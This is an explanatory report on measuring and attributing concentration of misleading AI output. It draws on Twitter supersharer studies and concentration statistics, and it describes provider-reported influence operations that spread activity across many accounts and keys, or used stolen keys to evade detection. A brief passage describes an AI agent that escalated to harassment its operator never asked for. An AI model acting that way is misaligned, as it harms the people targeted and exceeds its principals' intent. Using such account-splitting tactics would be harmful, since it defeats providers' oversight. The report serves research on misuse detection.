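# Do a few heavy producers account for most misleading AI output? Measuring, attributing and acting on concentration

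## Background: heavy sharers, AI systems and the question

AI systems write news articles, social media posts and answers to everyday questions, and some of what they write is false or deceptive. Misleading output is AI-generated text, images, audio or video that conveys a false claim or deceives people about who is speaking, whether or not anyone intended it. It could come in small amounts from very many sources, or mostly from a few heavy producers, meaning customers, programs or models that each generate a disproportionate share of the total.

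Researchers have a fairly clear answer for social media, based on studies of Twitter, now X. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 0.1% of registered US voters on Twitter accounted for nearly 80% of the fake news sources shared around that election. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that 0.3% of such voters accounted for 80% of the fake news links shared around the 2020 election. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) traced over a third of retweets of low-credibility content to posts by ten accounts. Researchers call such accounts superspreaders or supersharers. Low-credibility content means posts linking to sources that raters judge unreliable. The raters judge sources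 rather than individual articles, so some of the linked articles may well be accurate.

Misleading AI output could be similarly concentrated among a few producers, or it could be spread across many. The supersharers of 2020 seem to have worked by hand, retweeting persistently. Someone with a short program and a language model (software that generates text in reply to a written request, the prompt) can produce far more, which would favour concentration. But everybody else can use the same tool. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) says that generative AI lets more people produce health claims. That would favour a long tail of small producers.

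### From prompt to reader

Measuring concentration requires deciding what counts as a producer, which is harder for AI than for Twitter. In a hypothetical case, a marketing agency has a client who wants a city's mayor out of office. An employee gives a language model a genuine report about the city's water supply and asks it to rewrite the report to say that the mayor took a bribe from the contractor. The article appears on a website that looks like a local newspaper, an account on X posts the link, and a few thousand people see it.

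The agency is the actor, meaning the person or organisation that controls one or more accounts, keys or deployments. The client hires the agency and may never use an AI system. Investigators cannot always identify the client. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, traced about 70 fabricated news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

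The agency reaches the model through a provider, the company that runs the model and sells or gives access to it. The agency can open a chat account and type into a website, as most people do, or it can get an API key, a credential that lets a customer's software call the provider's model. One customer may hold many keys. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, an organisation can set up up to 100 workspaces for its teams and projects, each with its own keys.

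Conversely, many people can share one key. A company that builds an app on someone else's model may send all its users' requests through the same key. As a partial remedy, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, a tag on each request that distinguishes one end user from another. The person using a key may also not be its owner. In one of the criminal cases that Anthropic investigated, the attackers used a stolen key to run further attacks for roughly three weeks.

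The next link is the deployment, a model set up for a particular use, such as a chatbot, an app or an automated publishing program. Suppose the agency has a script that collects local news every morning, sends it to the model with fixed instructions about slant and length, and uploads whatever the model returns. The script and its instructions make up a deployment. An actor can run several deployments, and one deployment can switch between keys.

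Lawyers use some of these words differently. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer as whoever uses the system "under its authority". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the party using the system the user, and keeps "deployer" for an intermediate firm that adapts the model for a specific purpose. A deployer in either sense is a party, whereas a deployment is a piece of set-up that some party controls.

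The model itself can either relay a misleading claim, which means repeating one found in a prompt, a web page or training data, or make one up. In the hypothetical case, the claim about a bribe was in the prompt, and the model relayed it. If the employee had asked only for "something damaging" and the bribe had first appeared in the model's reply, the model would have made it up. A reader of the finished article cannot tell which happened, though the remedy may well differ.

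More than one model may be used to produce the same item. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who used ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. It also describes Chinese operators who ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines, where no provider sees the prompts.

The output is what the model returns. Others see it only when it appears on a publishing account, meaning a social media account, channel or website. The fake newspaper is one publishing account, and the X account that links to it is another. The person who wrote the prompt often runs the publishing accounts too, but this needs checking. In a Russian case, one prompt to ChatGPT returned seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. OpenAI could not establish how the text got from the chat to those accounts, which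 also seem to have posted material from elsewhere.

The chain ends with the audience. An item's reach is the number of people who saw it, or the number of views it got, and it can be zero. An actor who produces a lot of output may have negligible reach, and vice versa.

Nobody sees this chain from end to end. Reed and colleagues make this point about AI supply chains in general, and it applies here too. The provider has the prompts and the customer records, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot follow an influence operation once the operation is live. X has the posts and the accounts but not the prompts. Attribution means establishing which model, key, deployment or actor produced an item, and it requires someone to combine what each party holds. A statistical fingerprint in an image may point to a family of image generators, and a provider's authenticated record may narrow that to one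 deployment, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) cautions that neither identifies the person who published the image.

### Who is the producer?

On Twitter, the question of what unit to count barely comes up, because the unit is the account that posts. The platform's data link every retweet to the account that posted first, so researchers can add up the totals for each account. They differ over whether to credit the first poster or everyone who passes a link on, but they count accounts either way. Recent work on X still does this. For example, *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) separates human accounts that spread conspiracy theories from automated ones.

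At least six things could count as the producer of the article about the mayor: the agency, its key, the script, the model, the fake newspaper and the X account. There is a case for each, and the choice can completely change the result.

Some of Anthropic's cases show how much the number of producers depends on what is counted. A single Claude account was behind the French agency's 70 or so websites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts. That is one producer if Claude accounts are counted, but about 390, the sum of those figures, if publishing accounts are. In an operation in Bangladesh, one actor rotated through 29 Claude accounts and would look like 29 modest producers in a count of Claude accounts. In a case involving an Iranian opposition group, several people worked through one shared AI system, so a count of deployments would merge them into one producer.

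Counting by model has a different weakness. Most people use one of a few popular models, so those models must produce most AI output, whether accurate or misleading. If three models produce most of the falsehoods, the reason might simply be that they have most of the users.

One solution is to apply one rule consistently. *Whose Risks Count?*, which classifies 1,901 reported AI incidents by who held which role, explicitly counts the maker of an output as the deployer, not an account that only publishes it. That is sensible for assigning responsibility. But it leaves out the unit that the Twitter studies count, so a percentage obtained this way can't be compared with one from Twitter, however similar they look.

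### Deceivers, chatbots and agents

The agency in the example intends to deceive, but plenty of misleading output involves no intent to deceive. The chain is different in those cases, so we need to distinguish three situations.

When an actor uses AI to deliberately deceive people, all the links described above are usually present. Examples include romance scams, fake law firms and covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who conceal who they are or what they want. Much of the evidence comes from the providers' own investigations, and the providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. These cases are good evidence of how an operation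 works, but they don't reliably show what share of all misleading output comes from such operations.

A chatbot that repeats falsehoods to ordinary users is a different case. For example, someone asks about a medicine and gets guidance that went out of date two years ago. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* calls this "error at scale" and treats it separately from malicious use. One difficulty is that health agencies, which used to vet a small set of advisories, cannot check the millions of personalised variants that chatbots might give. There is often no publishing account, and each answer may have an audience of one. The person who asked holds the chat account, but it would be odd to call her the producer of the error. The other possible producers are the deployment, the model and the provider. If the chatbot relayed the claim from a web page, they also include the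 page and sometimes a deceiver who put the claim there for chatbots to find.

In the remaining situation, AI agents post by themselves. An agent is a model combined with tools, such as a browser or a messaging account, and a program that lets it take one step after another without a person approving each. Reed and colleagues draw the line where the person sets the goal and the software selects the means. Sometimes the goal is itself deceptive. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that each keep up many apparently independent accounts. It also describes an agent with the innocent task of reducing cancellations, which finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment that its operator never asked for. In both cases, the people affected see what the agent does but can't see the customer account behind it. The provider has that account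 but can't see what the agent does outside the provider's systems. One operator can run many agents at once, and a single task can start several more, so counts of agents are unreliable.

The word "agentic" does not show which situation a case belongs to. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, uses "Agentic AI Accounts" for accounts that produce AI content at scale, and a person could run one of those by hand. The operation in Bangladesh, by contrast, ran with very little human oversight once its program was in place, but it belongs with deliberate deception because a person built that program to fabricate news.

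### Why the answer matters

If a few producers account for most misleading output, then acting against them could remove much of it without affecting anyone else. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues make a similar argument about Twitter, where measures aimed at supersharers would affect only a tiny fraction of users. If the output comes instead from a great many small producers, most of it would remain even after a provider banned its hundred worst customers. Effort would then be better spent on the models or on the platforms where the output appears.

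Concentration is useful only if somebody can also act against the heavy unit. Banning one of 29 accounts achieves little if the same actor holds the other 28. Cutting off a heavy API key may also cut off thousands of blameless people who use the same app. OpenAI gives reducing that risk as one reason for tagging individual users. An actor can also go elsewhere. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the Chinese operators appear to have gone ahead without it, judging by status reports that one of them later asked OpenAI's model to edit.

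With chatbots, there may be no customer to ban. Heavy concentration could even make errors easier to correct, because if one popular model gives the same wrong answer to a million people, its provider can correct all of those answers in one place.

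## How social media studies found that few accounts spread most low-credibility news

The Twitter percentages come from two ways of counting. Two research teams counted the links that each American voter in a panel shared, while a third credited every retweet to the account that first posted the link. Both methods showed extreme concentration, but the top accounts under each belonged to different kinds of people.

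### Links shared by voters

To study what ordinary Americans shared around the 2016 election, Grinberg and colleagues searched Twitter for profiles that matched the names and locations in nearly two million voter registration records. They kept a match only if nobody else in the state had that name, and found a usable account for about 1% of the records. The panel had 16,442 members who were active on Twitter between August and early December 2016.

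The researchers compared the political links in the panel's tweets with a list of 300 fake news sites, which they defined as outlets that look like news organisations but lack the editorial checks that keep news accurate. Of the 89,875 political links that panel members shared, 6.7% led to a fake news site. Sixteen people, the supersharers, shared 79.8% of the fake news links. The median supersharer tweeted 71 times a day and shared 213 fake news links in the four months of the study, while the median panel member tweeted about once every ten days.

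This well-known result rests on only sixteen people. The figures above imply that the panel shared about 6,000 fake news links in total, and that each of the sixteen shared about 5% of them on average. By chance, another panel of the same size could easily have contained ten such people, or twenty-two. The researchers checked their most extreme accounts by hand, comparing each Twitter profile with what else they could find about the voter online, and removed two that seemed to have been hijacked.

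Baribi-Bartov and colleagues dealt with most of this problem by using a panel forty times larger. They matched voters to accounts in much the same way and updated the list of sites with ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists assess news outlets. They followed 664,391 people from August to November 2020 and found 2,107 supersharers, enough to describe them as a group.

In both studies, the researchers ranked people by how many fake news links they had shared and counted down the list until they reached about 80% of the total. They chose the 80% cutoff, and the finding is how few people it took to reach it. The rise from 0.1% of the panel in 2016 to 0.3% in 2020 is poor evidence that sharing became less concentrated, because the studies used different lists of sites and the 2016 figure is based on sixteen people.

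The percentages are also small partly because the panels include people who hardly ever share news. In 2016 only about 3,800 panel members shared any political link, and 6% of those, roughly 230 people, shared fake news. The sixteen supersharers were about 7% of that group. In 2020, 10,464 people besides the supersharers shared at least three fake news links, so supersharers were about 17% of everyone who shared that many. Sharing is still very uneven by this measure, but 7% or 17% is much less striking than 0.1%.

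Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked whether fake news was unusually concentrated in 2020 or whether a few people post most of the tweets on any subject. They sorted a sample of the panel's tweets into hundreds of topics and measured how concentrated each one was. Fake news was more concentrated than 99% of the topics, including those with a similar number of tweets or people.

The average supersharer of 2020 was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member, and 59% of supersharers were women. Republicans and residents of Florida, Arizona and Texas were over-represented. Supersharers shared a lot of political news in general, with the average one posting 15.9 political links a day, of which only 2.8 led to fake news sites. The researchers don't know whether supersharers shared fake news as activism, to misinform people deliberately, or for some other reason.

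### What the labels and the panels leave out

The lists rate outlets rather than individual articles. To test how much this matters, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues sampled 50 tweets linking to fake news sites and 50 linking to other news sites, read the articles, and searched for fact-checks of each article's main claim. The main claim was a known falsehood in 17 of the 50 articles from fake news sites and in one of the 50 from other sites.

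The label is informative, but only 34% of the sampled fake news articles made a main claim that a fact-checker had already rejected. Other articles may have made false claims that no fact-checker had examined, so 34% is best read as a minimum. The studies show that a few people shared most links to unreliable outlets, but they can't show that the same people shared most of the false claims, although that seems likely.

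The panels also leave out much of Twitter, because matching by name and place works only for people who use their real names. They miss pseudonymous accounts, media outlets and foreign operations. The 80% is a share of what the panel posted, a qualification that summaries often drop. For example, the University at Buffalo's press release *On Twitter, ‘supersharers’ spread majority of fake news* (2019) attributed 80% of the fake news to 0.1% of Twitter "users". Both studies also counted only political links shared during a US presidential election.

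### By hand or by machine

Researchers used to think that bots spread much of the low-credibility news. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) ran a bot detector called Botometer on accounts that had shared low-credibility articles. It labelled 6% of a random sample as bots, and those accounts had posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to low-credibility content. It labelled 33% of the most active accounts as bots. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of their supersharers were probably "cyborgs", accounts that a person runs with some automation.

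Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign of automation among supersharers in 2020. They used a later version of Botometer and checked its scores by reading tweets from 100 accounts with high bot scores in each group. If the scores had been accurate, at least 70% of those accounts should have been bots, but only about 7% of the supersharers in the sample looked automated. Supersharers also posted at the same times of day as everyone else, and only about 3.5% of them used apps that can post automatically.

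The researchers favor retweeting as the explanation. Retweets made up three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets, and original tweets only 6%. A retweet takes a second or two, so a determined person can make dozens a day without any software. The researchers say they cannot rule out more sophisticated automation.

A panel of registered voters excludes most bots by design, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier finding about bots, but it suggests caution about bot counts that rely only on a detector's score.

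### Spread credited to the first poster

Suppose a radio host posts a link to an unreliable article and 500 people retweet it, including a retired voter who retweets forty such links every day. A count of the links each person shares would credit the host and the voter with one share each for this article. DeVerna and colleagues would credit all 500 retweets to the host and none to the voter. Their method identifies the people who introduce links that spread, but not those who amplify them.

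The voter in this example could top a ranking of supersharers but not appear in DeVerna and colleagues' ranking. The supersharers of 2020 mostly retweeted, so the two methods probably identify largely different people, though neither study compares the lists.

DeVerna and colleagues used a 10% sample of all public tweets from January to October 2020. They kept 2,397,388 tweets, by 448,103 accounts, that linked to any of 738 sources fact-checkers had listed as unreliable. They did not match accounts to voters, so the data include pseudonymous accounts, organisations and people outside the United States. They also did not restrict the links to politics.

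They also asked whether the worst accounts could have been identified in advance. They ranked the 47,012 accounts that had posted at least one low-credibility link in January or February, then measured how many of the retweets from March to October went to the top accounts. They tried four rankings: by number of followers, likelihood of being a bot, total retweets of low-credibility posts, and h-index.

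The h-index comes from the study of academic careers. A scholar's h-index is the largest number h for which she has h papers with at least h citations each. DeVerna and colleagues replaced papers with posts linking to low-credibility sources, and citations with retweets. If an account made five such posts and other users retweeted them 40, 9, 4, 4 and 1 times, its h-index is 4, because four of the posts have at least four retweets but there aren't five with at least five. An account needs many widely retweeted posts to get a high h-index, so one with a single post that got 5,000 retweets has an h-index of only 1.

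Past rank predicted later spread very well. The ten accounts with the highest h-index in January and February received 34.6% of all retweets of low-credibility posts in the following eight months, and the top ten by total retweets received 34.3%. The ten accounts that were actually retweeted most in those eight months received 38.1%. The top 1,000 accounts received between 73% and 78%, depending on the ranking, compared with a maximum of 81% for any 1,000 accounts.

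The other two rankings did much worse. The ten accounts with the most followers received almost none of the later retweets. When the researchers removed more than 2,000 accounts in order of bot score, most of the low-credibility content remained. The researchers infer that bots rarely introduce such links, though they may help to spread them.

No ranking of accounts based on the first two months could have covered all the later retweets, because about 13% of them went to accounts that had posted no low-credibility link in that period.

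The top spreaders differ from the supersharers in the voter panels. DeVerna and colleagues examined 250 accounts that ranked highly on either the h-index or total retweets. By then, 128 of them were gone, including 111 that Twitter had suspended. Just over half of the remaining accounts were political. Most of these were anonymous partisan accounts, and some belonged to well-known pundits. Other remaining accounts belonged to unreliable media outlets or people who worked for them.

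The official accounts of the Democratic and Republican parties were also among the 250, which shows a weakness of labelling by source. An account with a huge following can rank highly by occasionally linking to outlets listed as low-credibility. Even among the accounts the h-index picked out, the median account had only 7% of its links going to low-credibility sources.

Research outside politics offers some support. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that verified accounts, which then mostly belonged to prominent people and organisations, were less than 6% of the accounts posting low-credibility vaccine content but received about 34% of the retweets. However, this study also covers only Twitter, and counting retweets again favours accounts with an audience.

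All of these studies use data from before Twitter became X. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues caution that shifts in the platform's users since then may have changed who the supersharers are, and that nobody knows how common supersharing is elsewhere. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of either voter-panel study on X.

### The "Disinformation Dozen"

The best-known claim of this kind about another platform, which led to a public dispute, came in March 2021 from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It announced that twelve people were behind up to 65% of anti-vaccine content on major social networks. According to its press release, *Disinformation Dozen* (PR Newswire, 2021), the figure came from a sample of content that users had posted or shared more than 812,000 times on Facebook and Twitter in six weeks. The figure for Facebook alone was 73%.

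Facebook's head of content policy, Monika Bickert, replied that August in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (Bickert, 2021). She said the twelve were responsible for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. She also objected to the sample of 483 items from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members. The campaigners had not explained how they chose the groups or how they decided what counted as "anti-vax".

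The two percentages differ by a factor of about 1,500 but don't contradict each other, because they are shares of different totals. The campaigners' total was the anti-vaccine content in their sample, measured in posts and shares. Facebook's total was all content about vaccines on the platform, including health agencies' advice and news reports, measured in views. The group's chief executive made this objection in *Fact-Checking Facebook’s Latest Disinformation Campaign* (Ahmed, 2021) and added that Facebook had not explained how it calculated its figure.

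The twelve's share of misinformation views depends on how common vaccine misinformation was, which Facebook did not publish. If misinformation made up 1% of all views of vaccine content, and everything from the twelve was misinformation, their 0.05% of those views would be 5% of the misinformation views. For their share to reach 73%, misinformation would have to make up only about one in 1,500 views of vaccine content. Ahmed complained that Facebook had repeatedly refused to say how many people had seen such misinformation.

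The two sides also disagreed about which content to attribute to the twelve. Facebook counted the twelve's own posts and links to web addresses associated with them. The campaigners checked each item by hand and counted it if one of the twelve appeared in it, or if it came from a website one of them controlled or was connected to. Ahmed argued that Facebook's method missed pictures and videos reposted by ordinary users and copies of articles on other people's blogs. If he is right, the true share of views was higher than 0.05%, though nobody outside Facebook could say by how much.

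Facebook's denominator is so large that almost anyone's share would look negligible, including that of the twelve. But the campaigners' figure covers only what circulated in 30 groups, which Ahmed confirmed were dedicated to vaccine misinformation. It is reasonable evidence that a few well-known people supplied much of the material that committed opponents of vaccines shared, but weak evidence about what the average Facebook user saw.

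DeVerna and colleagues later repeated the claim without its qualifications, as a finding that "just 12 accounts" were responsible for almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media. The original claim was about twelve people, who had many accounts between them. Bickert reports that Facebook had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the twelve and penalised nearly two dozen more. Counting by account would therefore have found at least about sixty producers.

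### What made the counting possible

Only Facebook had the figures that could have settled the dispute. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., was investigating what Meta, Facebook's parent company, had told the public about vaccine misinformation, and needed almost two years of litigation to enforce a subpoena. Meta then handed over about twenty internal studies, according to D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024).

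Twitter posts were public, each carried an account name, and Twitter supplied a 10% sample of all posts. Researchers could therefore calculate both the total and each account's share of it.

The studies also depended on accounts lasting, because a January ranking can predict October's only if the same people are still posting under the same names. Nearly a year after the Capitol riot of January 2021, 62.6% of the supersharers from the 2020 election were still posting. Someone who had divided the same activity among ten accounts would have dropped down the ranking or out of it. This was hard to do unnoticed in the voter panels, because the researchers had matched each member, a named person, to one account.

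Finally, the supersharers seem to have posted manually, which limits how much one person can share. Together, the 2,107 supersharers shared about 5,800 fake news links a day. Reaching the top of the list took months of persistence, so few people did it, and those few were easy to spot. With a language model, one person could match the group's daily total and divide the posts among enough accounts that none stood out.

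## Deciding what to count and calculating concentration

The Twitter studies used a published list of unreliable sites and the account name on every post. Researchers studying AI output can't rely on either, and they have to decide what makes an item misleading, how to add items up, whom to attribute them to and which months to cover.

### What makes an item misleading

Labeling sources, as the Twitter studies did, takes the least work. It saved DeVerna and colleagues from reading 2.4 million tweets, and another team could repeat their count exactly. The method works if outlets stay the same long enough for raters to assess them, which is much less likely with AI.

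When NewsGuard announced a system for detecting "AI content farms", it had identified 3,006 of them, more than double the number a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 every month. At that rate, it would find more sites in about two months than the 738 on the list that DeVerna and colleagues used. Software flags candidates, but analysts still review them, so a new site can publish for some time before it appears on any list.

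Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports on an investigator who has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. This count and NewsGuard's may use different definitions. NewsGuard requires, among other things, clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content and strong evidence of little human supervision. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that lists checked by hand contain only a fraction of these sites.

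A site can also keep a good rating it no longer deserves. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company that bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms, which its owners say get 50 million page views a month. If a rater last checked such a site before the sale, a study using that rating would count everything on the site as reliable.

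Replacing the list of unreliable sites with a list of AI content farms wouldn't solve the problem, because "AI content farm" describes how a site makes its articles, and articles generated without human oversight can be accurate. Source labels also don't help with a chatbot's answer or a post without a link.

These errors probably don't cancel out. A source list will miss heavy producers who open new sites every week, so source labels likely understate concentration among people who use AI to publish.

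Checking the claims themselves is the alternative closest to the definition of misleading output. It works for chatbot answers, unlinked posts and brand-new sites. But it is slow, and fact-checkers tend to examine claims that have already attracted attention. They might never check the invented story about a mayor's bribe, which a few thousand people in one city read. Checking claims also misses a true story posted by someone pretending to be a local journalist.

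Labelling deceptive behaviour would catch the fake journalist. If investigators establish that one agency runs 70 fake newspapers, they can label all of the output without checking each article. But this method somewhat raises the measured concentration, because investigators pursue large operations and label everything they publish, while they never investigate a thousand people who each publish one fabricated story. Behaviour labels also exclude honest mistakes by chatbots.

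Finally, a provider has the prompts, so it can count outputs that break its own usage policy. But policies differ between providers and change over time, so a rise in violations may only reflect a new rule. If a chatbot gives outdated medical advice and nobody meant to mislead, the output usually violates no policy.

Checking claims in a random sample of output seems the best of these options for estimating concentration, with behaviour labels counted separately. The sample would have to be large, because if 1% of outputs are misleading, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about 100 misleading items, spread across all the producers.

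### What to add up

Providers already count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because they usually bill by them, but tokens are a poor measure of misleading output. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of traffic from a commercial platform that hosts models such as DeepSeek, during which 314,970 users sent 6.12 billion requests. Dividing the token totals by the number of requests gives about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. A count that included input would mostly measure what customers sent to the models.

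Counting only output tokens has problems too. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of traffic on Alibaba's cloud service, found that this working can be four times as long as the answer on average. A customer who switched to such a model could appear to produce five times as much text, most of which no reader would see. Length also has little to do with deception, since a false tweet may do more harm than a long essay with one wrong date.

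Counting each reply from the model as one output avoids most of this. But a reply can contain several items, like the one in the Russian case with seven tweets. An actor who asks for fifty tweets at a time would look fifty times less productive than one who asks for the same tweets individually.

Whether to count items or distinct claims depends on the purpose. Suppose one actor posts the same lie 10,000 times and another posts 100 different lies once each. A platform trying to stop its users being flooded would count items and treat the first actor as the heavier producer, while a fact-checker, who has to investigate every new claim, would count claims and treat the second as heavier. Repetition can change the totals a lot. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that 34.1% of messages on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, were exact duplicates.

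Only published items could mislead the public, and outsiders can count only those. Counting only published items excludes drafts that the customer threw away and most chatbot answers, which are read but never published.

Readers can easily mistake a measure of spread for a measure of production. DeVerna and colleagues describe their top ten accounts as responsible for "originating" over 34% of low-credibility content, but that figure is a share of retweets. The accounts' share of the posts themselves may have been far smaller.

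### Whose output, and over what period

There is something to be said for every candidate for the producer:

- An API key is easy for the provider to count and to switch off.
- A deployment has one set of instructions, so its errors may have a common cause that somebody can fix.
- An actor makes the decisions, and is the right unit for anyone who wants to know how many people are behind the deception. It is also the hardest to establish.
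- A model is the natural unit for errors that a chatbot makes with everybody.
- A publishing account is visible from outside, and allows comparison with the Twitter studies.

A customer in traffic records may not be one person. Xiang and colleagues count "clients", and a client may be a single end user or an application, such as a chatbot, with many users of its own. Nixon and colleagues suggest that their heaviest users may be automated applications, proxies that pass on other people's requests, or routers that choose a model for each request, so one "user" may represent thousands of people. They also saw groups of users start using the same model at the same time, and suspect that some may be related accounts that split traffic to stay under the platform's limits, in which case the data may count the same user several times.

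The best approach is probably to count by the smallest unit that somebody can act against, then group those units by actor as far as the evidence allows, and publish both results. A large difference between the two results would be informative.

The period measured matters because usage changes quickly. In the data from Nixon and colleagues, DeepSeek models dominated in the early months, but traffic later spread across many more models. A concentration figure for the whole year would describe neither situation. Over a very short period, one customer running a large job can dominate the traffic. Xiang and colleagues traced a burst of traffic one Tuesday night largely to a single client.

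In any ranking, some of the top producers are also there because they had an unusually busy month. To allow for this, researchers can rank producers in one period and measure their share in the next, as DeVerna and colleagues did. This share is usually a little lower than that of producers picked with hindsight, but it is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whom to act against, because they have to choose before they know what each producer will do next.

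### Top share, the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

Suppose a provider has ten API keys, which produce 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 25 and 150 misleading items in a month, 200 in total. The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, which is the percentage of all misleading output that comes from the most productive units, such as the top 10%. The top 10% of keys, which is one key, produces 150 of the 200 items, or 75%. The top 20% produces 87.5%.

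Top shares are easy to understand, but an author can choose the cutoff that gives the most striking one. Criminologists have the same problem when they describe how crime clusters in a few streets. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) recommends the Lorenz curve, which economists devised to show income inequality. Their version lists the units from most to least productive and plots the cumulative percentage of output against the cumulative percentage of units. For the ten keys, the curve rises from zero to 75% at the first key, 87.5% at the second and 91.5% at the third, then flattens towards 100%. Every possible top share is a point on this curve. If all keys produced equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal line.

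The Gini coefficient summarises the curve in one number. It is the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area above the diagonal. It is 0 if all units produce equally and close to 1 if one of many units produces everything. To calculate it without drawing anything, rank the keys from least productive (rank 1) to most productive (rank n). Multiply each key's rank by its share of total output, and add up the results to get S. Then:

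G = (2S − n − 1) / n

For the ten keys, multiplying each key's rank by its number of items and adding the results gives 1×1 + 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×2 + 5×3 + 6×3 + 7×5 + 8×8 + 9×25 + 10×150 = 1,874. Dividing by the 200 items gives S = 9.37, so G = (18.74 − 11) / 10 = 0.77.

With only ten keys the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.9, even if one key produces everything. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects for this and gives 0.86 here. The correction is negligible when there are thousands of keys.

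A single number loses information. If 10% of keys split 60% of the output equally, and the other 90% split the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if half the keys produce equal amounts and the other half produce nothing. The first case has obvious heavy producers and the second has none, so the curve, or at least a few top shares, is worth publishing alongside the coefficient.

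### Splitting keys and adding inactive ones

Now suppose the actor behind the busiest key replaces it with 30 keys that produce 5 items each. The actor still produces 150 items, but there are now 39 keys. The top tenth is four keys, which produce 25, 8, 5 and 5 items, or only 21.5% of the total. Repeating the calculation with 39 ranks gives S = 23.695 and a Gini coefficient of 0.19. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that there was no heavy producer.

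The opposite happens if the provider leaves the ten original keys alone but includes 990 others that produced no misleading items. Let N be the new number of keys, 1,000. The inactive keys take the lowest ranks, so the rank of every active key rises by N − n. The shares of the active keys add up to 1, so S also rises by N − n. Putting the new values into the formula gives:

G' = (2(S + N − n) − N − 1) / N = (2S + N − 2n − 1) / N

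The original formula can be rearranged as 2S = nG + n + 1. Substituting this and simplifying gives:

G' = 1 − (n/N)(1 − G)

With n = 10, N = 1,000 and G = 0.774, the new Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.01 × 0.226 = 0.998.

| What is counted | Keys | Share of largest key | Share of top tenth of keys | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten keys | 10 | 75% | 75% | 0.77 |
| Largest key split into 30 | 39 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 0.19 |
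| 990 inactive keys added | 1,000 | 75% | 100% | 0.998 |

The headline changes as much as the coefficient. "10% of keys produce 75% of misleading output" becomes "0.1% of keys produce 75% of misleading output", which sounds a hundred times worse. Similarly, DeVerna and colleagues identified ten accounts that they describe as 0.003% of accounts, because about 394,000 accounts posted or retweeted low-credibility links in the later period. Those ten are 0.02% of the 47,012 accounts that the researchers ranked.

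Holtz's Gini coefficient for activity on Moltbook, 0.839, covers only the 6,159 agents that posted or commented. If he had been able to include an equal number of silent agents, the coefficient would have been 0.92, even though the number of messages was the same.

Stating plain numbers, such as "one key produced 150 of the 200 items", prevents confusion about inactive units but doesn't correct for one actor splitting output across several keys. The only way to correct for this is to find out which keys belong to the same actor. Conversely, when all of an app's users share one key, output looks more concentrated than it is.

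### What chance alone would produce

There may well be fewer misleading items than customers who could produce them, which would make concentration look higher than it is. In an example from Bernasco and Steenbeek, ten crimes happen in ten places, one in each, so the Gini coefficient is 0. Deleting five of the crimes at random raises it to 0.50, because half the places now have no crime, even though the underlying pattern is the same.

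They propose comparing the observed distribution with the most equal one that is possible with so few events. With c events and n places, and c smaller than n, the corrected coefficient is:

1 − (n/c)(1 − G)

Assaults and break-ins in The Hague were about equally concentrated across 14,375 street segments, after correcting for the small number of assaults (7,135 over three years). The correction lowered the Gini coefficient for assaults from 0.86, which had made them seem much more concentrated, to 0.72. The coefficient for break-ins, which were numerous enough to need no correction, was 0.73.

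This correction barely helps with the 990 inactive keys. The 200 items could have come from at most 200 keys, so at least 800 keys had to be empty. The correction allows for those 800 but still counts the other 190 inactive keys as evidence of concentration. The result, 0.989, is reasonable only if those keys belonged to customers who could plausibly have produced misleading content.

In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) compare the real concentration of crime with the concentration that results when a computer assigns crimes to street segments at random. They point out that even the most equal distribution is the wrong comparison, because chance does not spread events equally. In New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, they found that most types of crime were still concentrated, but less than earlier studies had suggested.

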